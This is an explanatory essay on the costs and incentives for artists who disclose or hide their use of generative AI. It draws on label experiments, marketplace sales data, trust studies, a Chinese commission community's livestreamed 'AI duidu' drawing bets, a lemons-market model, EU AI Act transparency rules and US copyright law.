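Kickstarter projects resemble art more than banner ads do, because they have a named creator to support. But backers pay for something that doesn't exist yet, so unlike buyers of a finished painting, they may worry that a less competent creator won't deliver.

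### Likes and followers

Many artists find customers on social media, although likes don't earn them money directly. *Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024) compared TikTok posts from before and after the platform made AI disclosure compulsory. According to Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?*, posts with a disclosure got 7% to 8% fewer likes than comparable posts without one.

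In the version published in 2026, Carney and colleagues also report eight experiments on the reasons for the drop. Disclosure weakened people's "parasocial connection", the one-sided bond that followers feel with a creator, partly because they thought the creator had made less effort. Disclosures that signalled more effort reduced the loss. Concerns about quality and a general dislike of AI didn't explain the drop. The penalty on TikTok therefore seems to come from the creator's lower standing rather than a lower opinion of the post.

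*AI labels reduce social media engagement*, from Copenhagen Business School, describes another 2026 study, in which Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer showed people identical content under different labels to test whether they distinguish between degrees of AI use. Engagement fell substantially when the label said the content was fully AI-generated, but fell significantly less when it said "AI-enhanced". The drop was largest for emotional content, which is a concern for artists because so much art aims to move people.

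Many platforms don't distinguish between work edited with AI and work generated by it. According to *Made with AI*, their rules cover content that AI has "created or significantly edited". An artist who used AI for one large edit could get the same label as someone who generated the whole picture, and perhaps lose as much engagement.

### Songs

Songs are closer to art than ads are, because listeners choose them for their own sake and often follow the artist. The main evidence on songs comes from surveys and experiments, not streaming data. *When Music is Made by AI* (Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, 2026) reports three studies with German-speaking participants. In the first, a survey of 2,000 people in 2018 and 2021, most respondents did not object to AI-generated music.

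The other two studies, both from 2024, were label experiments. In one, 425 people rated electronic dance music, and disclosing that AI had made the songs didn't lower their ratings. The other had 1,248 participants and included pop as well as dance music. The researchers varied both whether AI had made a song and whether listeners were told. Listeners who weren't told said they were more likely to listen again to the AI songs than to the human ones, and were willing to pay the same for both. Disclosure lowered both interest in listening again and willingness to pay.

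Friedrichsen and colleagues explain in the online magazine ProMarket that pop listeners accounted for most of this effect. Fans of electronic music may mind less because they already expect machines to make much of the sound. It is unclear from the article whether participants could end up spending their own money, so the effect may be a fall only in stated willingness to pay.

Other music studies disagree about the label's effect. Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI* describes work by Wu and Holmes, who found that an AI label made listening a poorer experience even when a human had composed the piece. But PsyPost's *An AI label fails to trigger negative bias* reports an experiment in which people showed no negative bias against pop songs labelled as AI-generated and rated them higher for emotions such as happiness and awe.

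University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music — until they press play* (2026) reports that 88% of people said they preferred human-made music in the abstract, but within a minute of listening they rated the same song just as highly whether it was labelled as AI-generated or human-made. Even people who enjoyed the AI music, however, were 15–25% less willing to endorse it, for example by sharing it or exploring the artist's other work. A musician could therefore lose new fans even if ratings don't fall.

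### One in six uploads, one in 40 purchases

Sales shares record what people bought, but they isolate the label much less well. CGTrader is an online marketplace for 3D models, which game designers, architects and video producers use as components. CGTrader's *3D Model Market Trends 2026* (2026) covers June 2025 to May 2026:

| | AI-generated models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Of every 1,000 uploads | 176 | 824 |
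| Of every 1,000 purchases | 26 | 974 |
| Of every $1,000 in revenue | $11 | $989 |

If AI models had sold as often per upload as the others, they would have made up 176 of every 1,000 purchases instead of 26. By this measure, an AI upload sold about an eighth as often as another upload:

(26 / 176) / (974 / 824) ≈ 0.125

Each AI sale also earned about 42% as much as a non-AI sale. With both gaps combined, an AI upload earned about a nineteenth as much as a non-AI upload.

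However, much of the gap in purchases could be due to AI models being new to the site. The upload figures count models added during the year, but buyers choose from the whole catalogue of more than two million. Rogelberg (2026), in *'Buyers aren't yet opening their wallets'*, reports that CGTrader had allowed AI-generated uploads for only about a year. So AI models must make up a much smaller share of the catalogue than of recent uploads.

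A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. CGTrader says that supply grew by 18.5%. If this means the size of the catalogue, then for every 1,000 models at the start of the year there were 185 more by the end, about 33 of them AI-generated:

AI share of the catalogue = 33 / 1,185 ≈ 2.8%

AI models would then have made up at most 2.8% of the catalogue and received 2.6% of purchases, so there would be little sign that buyers avoided them. Their share of purchases also rose from about 1% to 3.5% during the year, as one would expect while AI models accumulated in the catalogue. But if supply means new uploads per year, CGTrader's figures aren't enough to calculate the AI share of the catalogue.

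Cheaper models normally sell more often, so even if AI-labelled models sold as often as the rest, doing so at 42% of the price would still suggest weaker demand. Quality is one likely reason. Across the site, models with a quality rating of 9 earned about seven times as much as those rated 5. In CGTrader's survey of buyers, 20% had tried AI and found it not good enough, 7% used it only with heavy editing and 5% said it worked well. Most of these buyers seem to have objected to the product rather than its label.

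404 Media's *AI Generated 3D Models Flood Market* also reports that CGTrader ranks models partly by past sales, which makes it harder for any newcomer to be noticed. CGTrader's chief executive, Dalia Lašaitė, calls work in which a designer directs the AI "AI-accelerated" rather than "AI-generated". If sellers make the same distinction, many co-created models may be in the "other" column.

These results probably apply better to stock illustrations than to paintings. A game studio buying a car model needs it to work in its software, and may not care who made it. AI stock work can still sell, since AI images on the platform Goldberg and Lam studied took sales from human artists.

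### Why AI tags are unreliable data

There is much less direct evidence on purchases of visual art. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues still listed the effect of reliable disclosure on choices and willingness to pay as a question for future studies. Many image sites have AI tags, but comparing sales of tagged and untagged work could be misleading for several reasons.

Some tags affect sales by making work harder to find. Thacker (2025) reports that when the digital-asset shop Cubebrush began requiring sellers to tag AI-generated products in 2025, it also began hiding tagged products automatically. Sales of tagged products would fall there even if no buyer objected to AI.

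Work without an AI tag can still be AI-generated. Creative Market relies on sellers to disclose AI use, and Sketchfab warns that AI models may appear under its "Human Created" filter if their makers haven't flagged them. Automatic labelling also misses many cases. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) uploaded AI-generated content carrying standard digital markers of its origin to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and the platforms labelled only 61% of it.

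Labels can also improve how people see the unlabelled work around them. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed people Instagram-style posts and found that labelling some images made the unlabelled ones seem slightly more authentic. This effect was about a fifth the size of a label's direct effect. If a label lowers one picture's authenticity rating by 10 points, the unlabelled picture beside it gains about 2, which makes the gap between them about 12 points.

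Tags also group different kinds of work together. Adobe's *Generative AI content guidelines* require one label for everything created with generative AI software, and Sketchfab's filter has no category for co-created work. Low sales of tagged pictures could therefore be mostly due to quickly generated images. In that case, they would be weak evidence of how buyers respond to a composition that took an artist weeks.

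### AI notices on computer games

Steam, an online store for computer games, has required developers to disclose generative AI since January 2024, and its notice covers a lot of co-created work. According to *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (2026), the current rule covers AI content that ships with the game but not AI tools used only in development. A game needs a notice if it has even a few AI-generated textures, but it may not need one if its programmers used an AI coding assistant.

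Developers complain that Steam's AI notice alone attracts bad reviews, however little AI they used. The evidence for this is weak. Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic (2026), in *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam*, searched negative reviews for words linked to criticism of AI. The rate was 22.3% for 70 games with a notice and 17.2% for 19 games without one, a difference that could be due to chance. Their list also included words such as "lazy" and "soulless", which players use about all kinds of bad games.

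*AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (Madanamootoo and Alla, 2026) found no sign of a penalty in overall ratings. Games in the sample that disclosed AI had a median of 85.9% positive reviews, which is typical for Steam. Madanamootoo co-founded a company that makes AI tools for game developers and so has an interest in the result. Ratings also exclude players who saw the notice and never bought the game. A better test would compare sales of games already in the store before and after their developers added a notice, because the games would stay the same.

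## Is an artist better off disclosing or staying silent?

The disclosure penalty measures how much worse an artist does by disclosing AI use than by staying silent and never being found out. An artist who stays silent and is later found out may end up worse off than if they had disclosed it.

### Trust after disclosure and after exposure

The best evidence on exposure comes from Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, trust researchers at the University of Arizona. Ober reports in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (2025) that they ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, and disclosing AI use lowered trust in every one. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor graded with AI, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or required, even among people who often used AI themselves.

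Schilke and Reimann also tested gentler disclosures, such as saying that AI had only done the proofreading or that a human had reviewed the output, but trust still declined. This doesn't necessarily contradict the evidence that a good account of the process softens the penalty. These disclosures played down the AI's part without describing what the person contributed, and trust could still decline even if the penalty were smaller.

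*Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (University of Arizona, 2025) reports that trust fell further when someone else revealed the AI use than when the user disclosed it. It concludes that being upfront "may ultimately be a better policy", but that follows only if exposure is likely enough, or damaging enough, to outweigh the certain loss from disclosing.

Schilke and Reimann's 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, tests why disclosure lowers trust. In an experiment with a written scenario, disclosure made a person's way of working seem less typical. That made the person seem less committed and then less authentic, which lowered trust. A second experiment found the same pattern. If trust falls because AI use seems unusual, the loss should shrink in professions where AI becomes routine. That could take longer in art than in office work, since most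 of the professional artists in Jiang and colleagues' survey never used generative AI.

### How likely exposure has to be

For a single sale, suppose disclosure would cost the artist a share *d* of the fee, exposure would cost a share *e*, and the chance of exposure is *p*. Silence then costs less on average when:

*p* × *e* < *d*, or *p* < *d* / *e*

If disclosure cuts the fee by 20% and exposure would cut it by 40%, an artist who stays silent loses less on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 50%. If exposure would cut the fee by 80%, the threshold falls to 25%.

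Over many sales the risk accumulates. Imagine an illustrator who completes 20 commissions a year, each with a 2% chance of exposure. The chance of exposure within three years is:

1 − 0.98^60 ≈ 70%

Exposure often comes late, though, so on average only about 41% of the commissions would come after it. If exposure cuts later fees by 40%, silence costs about 17% of three years' income, slightly less than the 20% lost by disclosing from the start. If exposure cuts later fees by 80%, silence costs about 33%.

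These percentages are invented, and a fall in trust needn't produce an equal fall in fees. The calculation also leaves out honesty, since an artist who sells AI-assisted work as hand-drawn deceives the client whether or not anyone finds out.

Some sellers escape exposure, at least for a while. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) describes a study in which Chakrabarty and colleagues ran an AI detector on 14,419 self-published fiction titles and matched them to Amazon sales records. Books with substantial amounts of detected AI text, none of which disclosed AI use, sold on a commercial scale and took top ranks from other books. However, detectors make mistakes, and novelists who use pen names can leave a reputation behind more easily than painters can.

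Artists who post digital images also risk having a platform label the work for them. When Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded files from ten AI tools in September 2026, Instagram labelled 14 of 17 and X labelled 7 of 17, so the same picture could be labelled on one site but not the other. The files were unedited outputs, and most carried standard digital markers of their origin. A painting copied by hand from an AI composition carries no such marker.

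### Suspicion without evidence

People may suspect AI even when an artist has nothing to disclose. In early 2026 Dibia collected 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers and found that 4.4% raised the possibility of AI authorship. The share was 35.1% (13 of 37 reviews) for books about generative AI and 5.7% for gardening books. Some reviewers pointed to evidence, such as ChatGPT responses left in the text. Others seemed to use "AI-generated" as an insult for shallow writing, which could hurt an author who has never used AI.

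In *But Can You Draw It Live?*, Shen, Carrera and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when such suspicions threaten an artist's living. They interviewed 17 members of a Chinese online community where people commission anime-style drawings, often of characters they invented. Members expect artists to oppose AI publicly, so an artist who quietly uses it is already misleading clients.

The community settles some accusations with an "AI duidu", a livestreamed drawing bet:

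1. An accuser challenges the artist in public, or the artist proposes the bet in reply to an accusation.
2. The two sides agree on rules and a stake, commonly two to three times the artist's commission price. An intermediary holds the money.
3. The artist draws a new picture live. The accuser often chooses the subject and reveals it only after the stream starts, to leave no time for generating an image.
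4. Artists and experienced commissioners vote on whether the artist used AI for the original picture, and the intermediary pays the winner.

In one case each side put up 800 yuan, and 252 of 287 voters ruled against the artist. Participants told Shen and colleagues that the money mattered less than the damage to the artist's reputation. Losing artists faced blacklisting and lost commissions, and some lost their certification on commission platforms. Some kept denying the accusation, particularly those whose customers didn't follow the community's disputes.

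Accusers won most of the bets. One interviewee guessed that only "maybe ten or twenty" artists had ever cleared themselves, and another suggested that people rarely challenge artists whose work looks normal. Even if that is right, a high success rate doesn't show that the votes are reliable. Suppose 80 of 100 challenged artists had used AI, and voters decided against 72 of them and 4 of the 20 who hadn't. Accusers would win 76 bets, but voters would have wrongly decided against a fifth of the artists who had used no AI.

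The livestream shows whether an artist has the skill to draw a comparable picture, which is only indirect evidence of how they made the original. A skilled artist who used AI to save time could pass, and an artist who didn't use AI could fail because they draw slowly, rely on reference pictures or get nervous in front of an audience.

Taking part is demanding even for someone who expects to win. The streams usually last two hours, but some have run overnight, and one set of rules limited bathroom breaks to five minutes. One accused artist drew for four hours after a full working day while viewers mocked the early stages. Another learned only after losing that finishing the drawing by hand wasn't enough to win. Refusing is also risky, because many people treat a refusal as a sign of guilt.

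One artist's bet ended without a verdict after the intermediary ran off with the money. The artist reported the online abuse to the police, who opened a case. The study offers little evidence on how well artists recover after a vote in their favour, because none of its three accused artists had won a bet. Shen and colleagues note that the community has few ways to restore a reputation.

The voting procedure suits co-created work especially badly. Members disagree about whether an artist may use AI for ideas or pose references, but the final question in the published votes was only whether the artist had used generative AI. A painter who brainstormed with a chatbot could honestly deny using AI on the picture and still lose the vote. Artists who use no AI keep sketches, layer files and recordings in case they need proof, and may hesitate to try a new style because a sudden change looks suspicious.

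### When clients haven't said what they allow

Agreeing on the rules before work starts could prevent some of these disputes. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) reports interviews with 41 freelancers from different industries about whether they tell clients about their AI use, and why. According to Shen and colleagues, research by Hwang and colleagues on the same problem found that freelancers struggled because clients' policies were ambiguous, treated AI use as a simple yes or no, and didn't address particular uses. The freelancers weren't generally resisting disclosure.

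An illustrator whose contract says "no AI" may not know whether that covers a tool for removing backgrounds. The illustrator could lose the job by asking the client, but asking removes the risk of a dispute after delivery. The illustrator can also explain exactly what the AI would do, which a general label leaves out.

### How expecting disclosure changes the picture

The decision to disclose can also affect the work itself. In *The Indirect Disclosure Effect*, Jussupow et al. asked design students to make two pictures on the theme "What Is Beauty?" with an image generator. The students were to assume that viewers wouldn't learn about the AI for the first picture but would for the second. Many aimed for realism and removed telltale errors in the first, and more of them made surreal pictures or let the AI's style show when they expected disclosure.

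The researchers then showed ten of the pictures to other people, describing each as the work of a professional designer who had used either traditional software or a generative AI tool. Disclosing AI use lowered quality ratings by about 0.9 points out of 10 and appeal by about 0.5 out of 7. Pictures made with disclosure in mind were rated about a point more novel, but the AI label lowered their ratings about as much as it did for the other pictures. Making a picture look openly AI-assisted therefore didn't reduce the penalty.

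The students always made the picture with undisclosed AI first, so practice may explain some of the differences between the two conditions. A second experiment avoided this by randomly assigning each designer to one condition. Designers who expected disclosure wrote shorter prompts and reported less effort. If artists respond to disclosure rules the same way, they could do less of the work that earns them credit. Disclosure lowered ratings by laypeople but had no direct effect on ratings by an expert panel, so an artist with a specialist audience may have less reason to stay silent.

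### When buyers can't tell the difference

Hidden AI use could also lower prices for artists whom nobody accuses of using it. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described how a market can fail when sellers know which used cars are good and buyers don't. Buyers offer what an average car is worth, so owners of good cars won't sell at that price. That lowers the average quality, so buyers offer even less.

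Suppose buyers value a human-made picture at £1,000 and an AI-enabled one at £400, can't tell them apart, and expect half of each. They will offer:

0.5 × £1,000 + 0.5 × £400 = £700

The artist who used no AI loses £300, and the artist who hides AI use gains £300 compared with disclosing it. What happens next depends on the lowest price human artists will accept. Imagine 100 human-made and 100 AI-enabled pictures. Of the human artists, 40 need at least £800 per picture, 30 need £650 and 30 need £500:

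| Round | Human-made pictures | AI-enabled pictures | Price offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | £700 |
| 2 | 60 | 100 | £625 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | £538 |

The process stops there because the remaining 30 artists will accept £538. The market survives, but it has lost 70 of the 100 human-made pictures, even though buyers would have paid £1,000 for each if they had known how it was made.

The loss depends heavily on the assumed £600 gap in value. If buyers valued AI-enabled pictures at £950, the first offer would be £975, and human artists would lose only £25. Studies that asked people to judge a work's worth suggest that the gap is large. The experiments with incentivised bids found little or no gap, though some were too small to rule out a moderate one. The value of co-created work also varies, since people seem to care which parts the AI did.

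Buyers also rarely depend on the picture alone. *Salvator Mundi* sold for about $60 in the 1950s as a copy and for $450.3 million in 2017 as a Leonardo, which shows how much attribution can matter. Dealers and collectors have long used provenance and expert opinion to deal with forgeries, and the art market has survived. An artist with a long record of sales has more to lose by cheating than a newcomer, so buyers have more reason to believe what the artist says.

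The model should therefore apply best to little-known artists who sell to strangers online. The commission community that Shen and colleagues studied fits that description, and one intermediary there said that the "entire trust chain from artist to commissioner simply snapped". But the study didn't measure prices, so it's unclear whether mistrust lowered artists' prices or drove them out of the market.

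Artists who use no AI can try to prove it, but the proof only helps if it is hard to fake. Anyone can promise in writing that they used no AI, so a promise proves little. A video of the work in progress used to be more convincing, but some commissioners now distrust recordings because AI can fake those too. For a co-created painting, even a genuine video can mislead, because it might show the artist applying every brushstroke without showing that software laid out the composition.

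### What the rules require

Mandatory disclosure would solve the pricing problem if everyone complied, but the European Union's AI Act leaves most art out. Its transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). One duty requires providers of AI generators to add machine-readable marks to their output. Rijsbosch and colleagues mention a four-month grace period for systems already on the market, which would have ended on 2 December. When the grace period was still a proposal, the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026) described it as covering the marking duty, so artists may not get a similar delay for their own disclosures.

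The duty that can affect artists covers people who use AI professionally to make a "deep fake", which is an image, recording or video that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. Under the European Commission's guidelines (2026), an AI image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower doesn't count, and neither does a cartoon version of an existing picture of a historical event.

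The definition of a deep fake is still wider than it sounds, because a subject counts as "existing" if it could plausibly exist. A photorealistic portrait of an invented person might therefore qualify, though it might not in an exhibition whose visitors don't expect it to show a real person. If a deep fake is part of an evidently artistic work, the artist must still disclose it, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the display or enjoyment of the work. The Commission's examples include AI music that resembles an existing artist's style. For text, the duty covers only publications that inform the public on matters of public interest, which excludes AI-generated fantasy novels.

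The European Commission includes artworks among the objects that a deep fake can resemble, and says that authenticity can depend on how something was made. An AI image presented as a photograph of a hand-painted canvas might therefore need disclosure, although the Commission's guidelines don't give this example. An oil painting based on an AI composition is less likely to fit the definition, since the rule covers AI-generated or manipulated images, audio and video.

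Social media rules also focus on realistic content. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that in August 2026 Instagram required creators to label photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio, but not still images. TikTok's rule covered realistic scenes or people and YouTube's covered photorealistic content, while X offered a label without explicitly requiring creators to use it. Under these rules, an abstract picture made entirely with AI would usually need no label.

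Sites that sell or fund creative work often ask for more disclosure. The Kickstarter and Steam rules described earlier apply whether or not the result looks realistic. Auction catalogues vary in how prominently they disclose AI, even at Christie's.

Platform enforcement also affects the artist's choice. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) explains that platforms typically combine self-reporting with automatic detection, and may make undisclosed AI work less visible or remove it. These penalties make exposure worse for the artist, so the chance of exposure must be lower than it would be without them for silence to be the better choice.

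### How copyright encourages silence

American copyright law gives artists a reason to hide AI use even if buyers don't mind it. Noti-Victor explains in *Regulating Hidden AI Authorship* that the US Copyright Office and courts protect only human authorship, which puts much AI-generated material straight into the public domain. An artist who discloses AI use may therefore lose the right to stop others from copying the work.

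In February 2023, the US Copyright Office decided that the AI-generated images in Kristina Kashtanova's comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* were not protected by copyright, although the book could still receive limited protection as a compilation. The Office has also begun to publish a searchable list of registrations that record whether AI produced a work, so an artist who discloses AI use to the Office can end up disclosing it to the public.

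The incentive is strongest for artists who sell the same image many times. Suppose an illustrator licenses a picture to 50 clients at £40 each, for £2,000 in total. A 20% disclosure penalty would cost the illustrator £400, but if the picture had no copyright and half the clients copied it for free, the loss would be £1,000. A painter who sells one canvas for £2,000 has much less to lose from copying.

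Noti-Victor goes too far in saying that work without copyright cannot be monetised. Anyone can copy the Monet image that SHL0MS used, yet a collector still paid for an NFT of it. Co-created work may also lose only part of its copyright protection, because the artist can still claim the parts a human made.

Public reaction adds to the incentive to stay silent. In June 2023 the director of Marvel's series *Secret Invasion* revealed that AI had generated the visuals in its opening credits. After an outcry, the studio that made the credits said that no artists had lost their jobs and that AI was one tool among many. Other studios could reasonably conclude that saying nothing would have been safer.

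Noti-Victor proposes changing these incentives through an existing doctrine called copyright misuse. If an artist claimed that a person had made the whole work and a court found otherwise, the artist could lose the ability to enforce copyright even in the human-made parts. The illustrator in the example above would then risk losing protection for any hand-drawn parts of the picture by hiding the AI. Noti-Victor also distinguishes AI that produces the creative core of a work from AI that only assists. Under that distinction, a painter would probably need to disclose taking a finished composition from an image generator, but not brainstorming with a chatbot.
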